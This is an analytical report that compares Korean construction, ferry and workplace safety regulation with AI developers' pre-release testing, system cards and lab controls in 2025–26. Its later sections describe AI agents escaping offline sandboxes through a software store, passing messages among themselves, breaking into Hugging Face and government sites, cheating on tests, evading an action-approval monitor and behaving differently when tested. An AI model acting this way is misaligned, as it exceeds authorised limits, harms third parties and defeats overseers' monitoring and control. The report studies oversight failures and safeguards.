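The series starts in the year the Act began, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. If deaths happened independently of one another, chance alone would typically make two of these counts differ by about 30. The changes from year to year up to 2025 are within that range or not far outside it. The fall of 91 in 2026 is about three times as large, so it is probably real, even allowing for accidents that kill many people at once.

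The Act was already four years old by then, which suggests that something else caused the fall in deaths. The labour ministry had tightened its inspections, and NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026) links the fall to what it calls a declared war on industrial accidents. Deaths fell from 210 to 150 in construction but rose from 119 to 132 in manufacturing, where a factory fire killed 14 workers in March. None of these figures is adjusted for the amount of work done, and a slump in building would also reduce deaths.

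A different, full-year count of deaths has stayed above 800 since the Act began, according to *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) in the business daily 이데일리. The newspaper also reports that many companies used to spend more on lawyers and compensation after accidents than on preventing them, and that safety budgets are now growing faster than research budgets. Executives have evidently noticed the law, but a larger budget doesn't necessarily make a site safer.

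Courts have mostly given suspended sentences under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. Of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, 36 received suspended sentences and one went to prison, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). 장 (2026) reports in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* that courts also suspended nine in ten prison terms in first verdicts. One exception is the case of the battery maker Aricell, where a fire killed 23 workers in June 2024. The Supreme Court upheld prison sentences of four years for its chief executive and seven for his son (Jung 2026, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*).

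A builder under schedule pressure has to weigh the expected penalty against the money saved by finishing early. A suspended sentence for one manager may not outweigh weeks of wages and equipment hire on a large site. Eight of the 11 companies with repeated serious accidents since 2025 were builders, according to 박's *중대재해 반복 기업 11곳 중 8곳은 ‘건설사’* (2026). On 1 October 2026 the National Assembly passed a bill allowing fines of up to 5 per cent of operating profit for a company that loses three or more workers in a year, according to 이데일리's *산재로 年 3명 넘게 사망하면 '영업이익 5%' 과징금 낸다* (2026). Fines of that size could change how builders weigh the risk, but the measure is too new for there to be evidence of its effect.

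### Ranking the measures

No Korean reform has evidence as good as that from the drug studies, which compared thousands of decisions. A weaker standard is whether a reform demonstrably did what it was designed to do.

| Evidence | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to work, at least at finding faults | Physical examination of finished structures | 716 defects in 176 bridges; missing bars in 23 of 102 car parks |
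| Plausible but unmeasured | Tighter workplace inspections | Deaths fell sharply in 2026, but nobody has ruled out other causes |
| Plausible but unmeasured | Independent ferry safety managers, weighing, identity checks | They remove known weaknesses, but there are no figures for overloading before and after |
| Plausible but unmeasured | Criminal liability for executives | Safety budgets rose; deaths changed little until inspections tightened |
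| Shown to fail or decay | Diagnosis before opening | Lawmakers dropped it after four years |
| Shown to fail or decay | Hired supervisors on building sites | Violations at 14 of 15 sites in 2002; missed faults at Gwangju and Geomdan |
| Shown to fail or decay | Dissolving the Coast Guard | The government reversed it |

Examining finished structures comes first partly because others can check the result. LH's first list of faulty car parks was incomplete, and outsiders could discover this by checking whether the steel was in the concrete. Once the concrete has set, others cannot check a supervisor's signature in this way.

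Measures that cost the industry money every year have tended not to last. The diagnosis before opening lasted from 1995 to 1999, and the strict 20-year age limit for ferries from 1984 to 1991. The ferry reforms of 2014–15 have already been in place longer than either.

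## Shortened testing before AI model releases

Testing before release costs the industry money every time, like the inspections that Korean lawmakers dropped. A company can't sell a model until testing ends, and a rival may release one in the meantime. Most of what outsiders know about testing times concerns OpenAI, and it suggests that the company cut them sharply between 2023 and 2025. What has happened since is less clear.

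### From six months to days

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4o, released a year later, is the clearest case of a launch date determining the testing schedule. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company's leaders had set a May launch date and that safety staff had about a week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who led the company's research on making models do what people intend, resigned the week of the launch and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024).

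The Financial Times report of April 2025 drew on eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. These people described short testing periods and less time and money for reducing the risks that testers found. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had less than a week in some cases.

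The eight sources were all anonymous, and people who dislike a policy are more likely to call a journalist. But OpenAI defended the shorter tests and did not dispute that they were shorter, so the cut is fairly well established. Its size is less certain. The six months for GPT-4 probably included time OpenAI spent retraining the model to fix problems testers had found, so some of the difference may come from what each person counted as testing. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. A one-week test would have missed those unless the tools had improved a great deal.

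The sources also complained about what the tests covered. For some tests, OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models, meaning train them further on specialised material, to see how much they could help a determined criminal. This requires purpose-built data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for these tests, and the safety report on o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such tests and that it documents what it does.

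Testers had also evaluated checkpoints instead of finished models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. Two weeks later, OpenAI learned from GPT-4o that a few small changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour.

Outside evaluators seem to have had more time since then. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. In that time it studied a few threats, including whether modest further development could make the model dangerous, but it did not look at misuse or at whether the model's goals matched its users'.

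For the 2026 releases, it is easier to establish who tested a model than how long the testing lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from two outside evaluators, the private firm Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) that OpenAI had paused the model about a month before launch because it triggered safety protocols.

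| Model | Release | Known testing time | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | Unnamed testers |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week for catastrophic risks | Unnamed staff |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Unnamed staff and testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for one outside evaluator | The evaluator |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Length unclear; two outside evaluators tested it before release | OpenAI |

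The pace of releases limits how long any test can last. OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the one for its successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, 75 days later. In between, it launched two smaller models, which *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) described as part of a "breakneck" run of releases. If OpenAI tested each top model for six months at that pace, it would have two or three in testing at any time (180 / 75 = 2.4). It could hire enough people to do this, but customers would always be buying a model two generations behind OpenAI's newest.

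### Whether faster tools make up for lost time

OpenAI's defence that automation makes up for shorter tests is plausible for faults a computer can search for by sending a model thousands of prompts, but doubtful for tests of fine-tuned models, which depend on experts and new data.

OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing records it presumably already has. If it logged the day testers found each serious fault, outsiders could see whether discoveries had mostly stopped well before the testing window ended. If testers were still finding new faults on the last day, the window was too short, however good their tools were. OpenAI could also keep the same team testing a few models for six months after release and count the additional faults it finds.

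Two teams that test a model separately can estimate how many faults both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose an inside team finds 12 serious faults, an outside team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The inside team found 6 of the outside team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all faults, so there should be about 20 in total (12 / 0.6). The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. If only 3 faults were on both lists, the estimate would be 40, with 21 still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the teams share tools and find the same easy faults, so the method would work best with evaluators who build their own tests.

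Comparing many releases, as Carpenter's team did with drugs, would be more convincing in principle but much slower. That study covered 337 drugs, while the leading developers have released only dozens of frontier models, each tested with different tools from the last. A developer may also give short tests to the models it worries about least, which would make short tests look safer than they are.

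### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failed release in enough detail for outsiders to follow the decision. It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

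The fault came from training. OpenAI adjusts a model by scoring its answers and training it towards the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether people like it. For this update the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked like an improvement separately, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

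Before release the model went through several checks.

| Check | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | In favour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | In favour, and decisive |
| Staff experts talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| Safety tests that can block a release | Concerned mostly with malicious users | Did not cover the fault |
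| Test for flattery | Did not exist | None |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had turned that research into a test that a model had to pass. The company then chose to trust good metrics over a few experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday the complaints were clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

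The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said little except that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, published three days later, disclosed the experts' doubts and the company's decision to override them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the first account thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. The second account is still the company's own, and no independent party has published the testers' notes.

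Neither account mentions a deadline. OpenAI might have left one out, but other details also suggest there wasn't one. The company expected the update to be subtle and did not plan to announce it, so it had promised nobody a date and could have delayed the release by a week with little harm. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, which may have made another one seem routine. A missing test and too much trust in what users liked explain the failure better than a deadline does.

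OpenAI's release decision resembles the decision to launch Challenger more than it resembles a rushed building. In both cases, experienced people sensed a problem they could not quantify, and managers relied on the numbers they had. But Boisjoly could name the part that would fail and say that people could die, whereas OpenAI's experts mostly worried about tone and did not identify the flattery.

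Unlike a builder, OpenAI could restore the previous version, and it did so for all users within five days of starting the release. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and withdrawing a model does not undo the conversations they had already had. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode was prompted by a newspaper article about people whose exchanges with a chatbot had harmed their mental health. Some such reports predate the update, so its share of the harm is unknown. The fault was also easy to spot because any user could notice the flattery. A fault that appeared only in rare conditions could have remained for months.

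OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the metrics looked good. The experts had lost because the burden of proof was on them, and this promise partly reverses that. The company said it had until then used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

There is some evidence that the promise had an effect. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped the October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the tests raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, gives the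 same reason, citing The New York Times. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI would have treated such a result as something to track. But its AI agents had also caused a series of embarrassing incidents that summer, so the 2025 reform may not be the only reason it dropped the launch.

### Safety reports that come after the release

OpenAI published no system card for the April 2025 update. In its second account, the company said it writes them for "big new launches", and it had classed this update as small. Other models came out in 2025 with a late report or none.

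| Model | Release | System card | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later | The release was experimental, and a card would follow |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities |

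Google's explanation is the weakest of the three, because the public could use the model from the first day, and labeling it "experimental" did not reduce the number of people exposed to it. OpenAI's is better, because GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model and a developer cannot sensibly write a full report on everything it sells. But the developer decides which models count as frontier models, so it also decides how strict the rule is. xAI's adviser, Dan Hendrycks, may well have been right that the tests took place, but outsiders could not check until August, when the model had already been on sale for weeks.

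A late card is less like after-the-fact approval, since publishing a card approves nothing, than like the Sewol's cargo form, which the safety manager filled in after the ship had left. In both cases, a later reader might assume that someone had used the document to decide whether to sail or release. The manager's figures were false, however, while there is no evidence that any of these cards contained invented results. A late card also doesn't prove late testing. A company may finish its tests in time and then take three weeks to write them up, remove trade secrets and get its lawyers' consent.

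Publishing a system card on release day helps less than it seems to. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day of the release, so customers could read it before using the model, but outsiders could not have raised objections before the release. Sampoong's owner also had his provisional permit on opening day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such cards at length, published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) four days after the card for those models appeared. AISI did at least some of its testing of GPT-6 Astra before the release and presumably told OpenAI what it found, but it published one set of results 25 days after the release and another, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on 1 December.

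A card would work as a hold point if a developer had to publish it, say, two weeks before release, and someone outside the release team had to answer any objections. None of the cards described here worked that way. OpenAI says it now has an earlier check: a model like GPT-6 Astra must pass a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) before the company's staff may use it.

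Gaps in safety reporting have also narrowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a separate safety report on an update to two smaller models. It has sections on deception, mental health and resistance to misuse. Such an update would probably have had no report in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes a log of changes made since publication.

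### Robinson's charge

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, Robinson led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, so he was well placed to know how much time the company allowed for those reports.

Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take enough care as a result (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A Chinese retelling, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that staff were too busy sprinting to have much chance to consider major changes. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or nuclear reactors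 from melting down.

The remark about major changes describes the same harm that the Rogers Commission found at NASA, where the next shuttle was on the pad before anyone had studied the damage to the last one. But the remark is testimony about a habit, and the passages that news agencies quoted do not mention a launch where someone skipped a particular test. They support the claim of schedule pressure but do not show which check it weakened.

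Critics questioned his motives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) collects comments from people who thought anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they held and sold. That would be useful to know, but owning or selling shares is a poor reason to dismiss him. An employee who still holds shares loses money if a warning is taken seriously, and the accuracy of what he wrote about launches does not depend on his finances.

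In response, OpenAI told Reuters that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). It told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

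The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced days before the essay, supports the first part of that answer, since a company that always put the schedule first would have released it. But one cancelled launch is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI handled the 12 launches Robinson oversaw. NASA had also postponed Challenger's launch the day before it flew. In its reply, OpenAI did not address Robinson's complaint that the people doing the work had no time to think.

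### For and against learning from use

Robinson's deeper objection was to iterative deployment, which he called trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable.

OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the GPT-4o episode that tests will not catch everything and that real use exposes problems the company could not have predicted. The best argument for iterative deployment starts from this limit. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A team that tries 10,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it appears about 5,000 times in the first week. No realistic extension of the test would make up that difference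 in scale, and a developer that waited for certainty would never release anything.

Small, frequent releases also make faults easier to trace, because each release contains fewer changes, and they give users, companies and governments time to adjust. A developer that held everything back for two years would then release a much larger jump in ability at once, with just as little experience of how people would use it.

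Robinson's proposals draw on aviation and nuclear power, where designers add layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. But those industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and NASA redesigned the shuttle's booster joint only after Challenger. So the first half of his argument does not by itself refute iterative deployment.

Whether trial and error works depends on how quickly the chance of a serious failure falls from one release to the next, and how quickly the damage such a failure would do grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lessons from each release halve the chance of a serious failure in the next, while the model's greater abilities make such a failure 1.5 times as damaging. The expected damage then falls by a quarter with each release (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), and trial and error works. If the damage triples each time instead, the expected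 damage rises by half with each release (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), and after four releases it is about five times as high. Nobody has measured the real rates, but a method that has worked well up to now can still be getting worse, even if nobody makes a new mistake.

The argument for learning from use also assumes that the developer can stop a failure once it appears. The developer could do so with flattery, but if a model has helped someone break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the model does not restore the patients' records.

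Robinson also warned, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently afterwards. OpenAI discusses this possibility in the GPT-6 Astra card. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, six months of testing will find no more than six days would. That weakens both OpenAI's case for automated tests and any demand simply to restore the old testing windows. Robinson therefore wanted developers to find scientific methods for ensuring that models behave safely when nobody is watching before they build markedly stronger ones. His opponents could reply that such methods may be hard to develop without strong models to study.

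The release of GPT-6 Astra gives a little evidence of how well a company learns from a failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a new test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

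AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cybersecurity tests. AISI ran the tests before GPT-6 Astra's release to see whether it would attack targets outside the test by way of software they relied on. To measure what the model would attempt, AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the figures do not describe what customers would see.

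The two tests used different scenarios, and either may poorly predict behaviour outside a simulation. But they rank the same two models in opposite orders. If both are accurate, OpenAI fixed the version of the fault it had already seen, and a related one got worse. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and the public learned of AISI's result on 28 September.

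## AI agent incidents and training pauses in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI later turned into a test for its models, happened before any release, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. OpenAI had never planned to sell the model that did most of the damage. Longer testing before release would not have prevented the harm, because the testing caused it. Any schedule pressure would therefore have affected work inside the lab that outsiders rarely see.

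### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI measures its agents' hacking ability with exercises inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. For these exercises, it switches off some of the safeguards in customers' versions because they would hide what a model can do.

One set of exercises, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Some of these were probably impossible. The agents kept trying anyway, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another during the break-in were among those 198.

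The sandboxes were supposed to be offline, but agents could fetch software from an internal store that had an internet connection. The agents learned to reach the internet through the store and to leave messages there for other agents. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an internal team notices | The leaders who handle the July outage do not learn how serious this is |
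| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store crashes, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | Staff take it offline and block the known routes |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | No alert leads staff to it for 11 days |
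| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discovers the intrusion itself and announces it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to the agents | OpenAI stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents already had the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they believed the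 scoring program would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not benefit them.

### Why nobody stopped the test

OpenAI published its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. The summary lists several causes, including training that had rewarded some forms of cheating, missing monitors, and warnings that staff did not pass on properly, but it does not mention a deadline.

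There is also no evidence that OpenAI set up the sandbox in a hurry. The company says it had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. But after late May, the software store was a known weak point. An internal team had seen agents use it for messages and had seen them reach the internet, yet hacking tests were still using it nearly eight weeks later.

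The decision of 27 June is the clearest case of staff treating a warning as minor. They had worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the store to leave each other messages and to move through the network. They may have felt that this explained the alert, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. NASA's engineers had similarly found reasons to tolerate each burned O-ring. However, OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff handled that month. If they had seen hundreds of harmless ones, the decision would look more reasonable.

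The leaders who dealt with the crash on 5 July did not know that the message board mattered, although other staff had found it eight days earlier. NASA's warnings about the O-rings became weaker on their way up to headquarters, but at OpenAI the warning seems not to have reached the people who needed it at all.

Schedule pressure, if there was any, most likely influenced OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents controlled part of the research infrastructure. The repairs closed the routes the agents had used, but new ones turned up within a day. Nobody seems to have asked why the agents were looking for routes. A longer stop might have given staff time to ask, but OpenAI has not said why it restarted so soon. David Robinson's essay about OpenAI sprinting between launches describes a general habit and does not explain this decision.

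OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the agents earlier. They read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert also does not stop a test, as the decision of 27 June showed. In October, an outside test found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

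OpenAI contacted Hugging Face nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The delay came from slow detection, since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary is slightly more self-critical, using "should" instead of "could".

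Almost everything known about these human decisions comes from OpenAI. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, but the agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had tried not to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in. Nobody with the powers of the prosecutors' experts at Sampoong has published an account of why OpenAI's staff let the test run.

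### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face incident involved an unusual number of agents, but other OpenAI agents also broke rules to finish a task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes several cases that OpenAI has disclosed. Agents found other developers' access keys online and used them to get data from the US Census Bureau. An internal model published a researcher's private access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof. In June, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

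The Australian case has the longest known delay in telling those affected. The breach happened in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September. It is unclear from TechSpot's account whether OpenAI knew in June and waited three months to tell the government, or did not detect the intrusion until September.

In another case, Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, and the department found no evidence that the agents had affected its website or databases.

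OpenAI had also paused internal deployment of a new model earlier in the summer. The model could work on one task for a long time and had learned to get around the system that approved its actions. Each step could look acceptable, but together the steps led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized after a similar build-up of separate decisions. After the pause, OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions.

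Anthropic and Meta reported similar accidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, saying their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. The published summaries of these cases do not link them to a schedule, and they contain little about how quickly the companies told the victims.

Similar failures at three companies within a few months suggest a shared cause. Models may have become better at hacking than the people who built the sandboxes expected. Britain's AI Security Institute argues similarly in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development. Competition could also explain the pattern, because the three companies were racing one another and may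 have put off strengthening their sandboxes. The published evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in two months. Sampoong's executives refused to make the same kind of decision on the store's last day, when they could have closed the cracked building until engineers had examined it.

| | Pause announced on 18 August | Pause of 20 September to 1 October |
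|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | An agent in training got past the controls that kept it offline |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| Before restarting | Stronger sandboxes, tighter internet controls and wider monitoring | Confirmed repairs and further attacks by testers |

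Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the August measures delayed its research and cost a great deal. Some smaller training runs continued, but many of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

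A written rule prompted part of the August slowdown. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out that level for Astra. It therefore acted on the possibility of danger without waiting for proof, whereas NASA's managers wanted proof of danger before they would delay the Challenger launch.

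OpenAI's announcement does not name anyone who made the decision to pause. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of its own leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. The leadership, which is also responsible for launches, presumably ordered the pauses.

The August pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI released it on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. Seventeen days later, an agent in training found a gap that the August repairs had left in the controls meant to keep it offline, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

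The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led staff to them. One incident in each period is thin evidence of improvement, and an agent consulting a chatbot did far less harm than the agents at Hugging Face. Still, this is one of the few cases where a real failure tested an AI lab's countermeasure soon after the lab introduced it, and the countermeasure at least partly worked.

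Stopping the agent took much longer than finding it. The automatic shutdown failed, and the agent's training run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was in that category, the run was stopped about two hours late.

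OpenAI stopped training for the second time and did not resume training the model involved. It planned a new run with further work on the model's behaviour. Staff added blocks in two independent layers so that a single gap could no longer let an agent out, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The 30-minute rule may outlast the particular repairs because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests this was unclear on 7 July.

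### The November controls

On 18 November, OpenAI brought these changes together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets different safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff and release to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet trust a model's training to prevent harm.

Some of the controls limit what a model can do, and others make people stop and decide.

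| Control | What it does | Is it a hold point? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training without live internet access | Limits what a model can reach | No, work continues behind a barrier |
| Central halt | Stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | No, it is an emergency stop |
| 30-minute rule | Makes staff pause after a severe alert unless they can show it is false | Only after something has gone wrong |
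| Safety case (proposed in September) | Sets out the evidence that the work is safe enough | It would be, if nobody could start without one and someone could reject it |
| Review before staff use and again before release | Assesses the model and its safeguards before more people use it | Yes, though the company reviews its own work |

Keeping frontier training offline removes the weakness that agents exploited in July and September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company now continually tests this isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it calls in security staff and automatically stops the job.

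The central halt, a system called Control Room, cuts off the model at the shared machinery that runs all research models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop into a particular program. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it also stops a model's output if the system itself fails. A fault should therefore interrupt research rather than leave an agent running.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. On 20 September, the stop came two and a half hours after the first human response. Control Room could have removed the part of that delay caused by the failed shutdown. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff knew what the agents were doing and chose to let them continue.

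A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The company regarded full safety cases as a goal and was still drawing up a framework for them.

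Written arguments can give false comfort, as the signed waivers for the shuttle's joint did. A safety case for training would be more useful if it stated in advance what evidence would make the company stop. For example, the company could commit to ending the run after one unauthorised connection to the internet. Staff would then not have to decide during an incident whether an alert was serious.

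The reviews are the most important of the November measures for internal deployment. A model that passes the first review leaves the sandbox, and staff can use it on real work, where it has access to the internet, OpenAI's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before this first review, staff test how the model behaves and how easily they can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at any alerts from when only staff were using the model.

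The reviewer's independence is the weak point. The Safety Advisory Group can examine the decision at each stage but does not have to examine every one, and the framework lets the leadership reject its advice. NASA's bar on flying with the faulty joint had the same weakness, because the manager who imposed it could also waive it. OpenAI's reviews will have proved their value when a reviewer first blocks a model that the company badly wants to use and the leadership accepts the decision.

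### The cost of stopping

The new safeguards slow OpenAI down even when nothing goes wrong. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. A 30-day job on a fixed set of chips would therefore take about 36 days with monitoring. OpenAI could avoid the delay by buying more chips, but that would take money from other research. Korean lawmakers dropped the early inspection of bridges because of this kind of regular expense, and the pressure to trim monitoring will be strongest after a long period without incidents.

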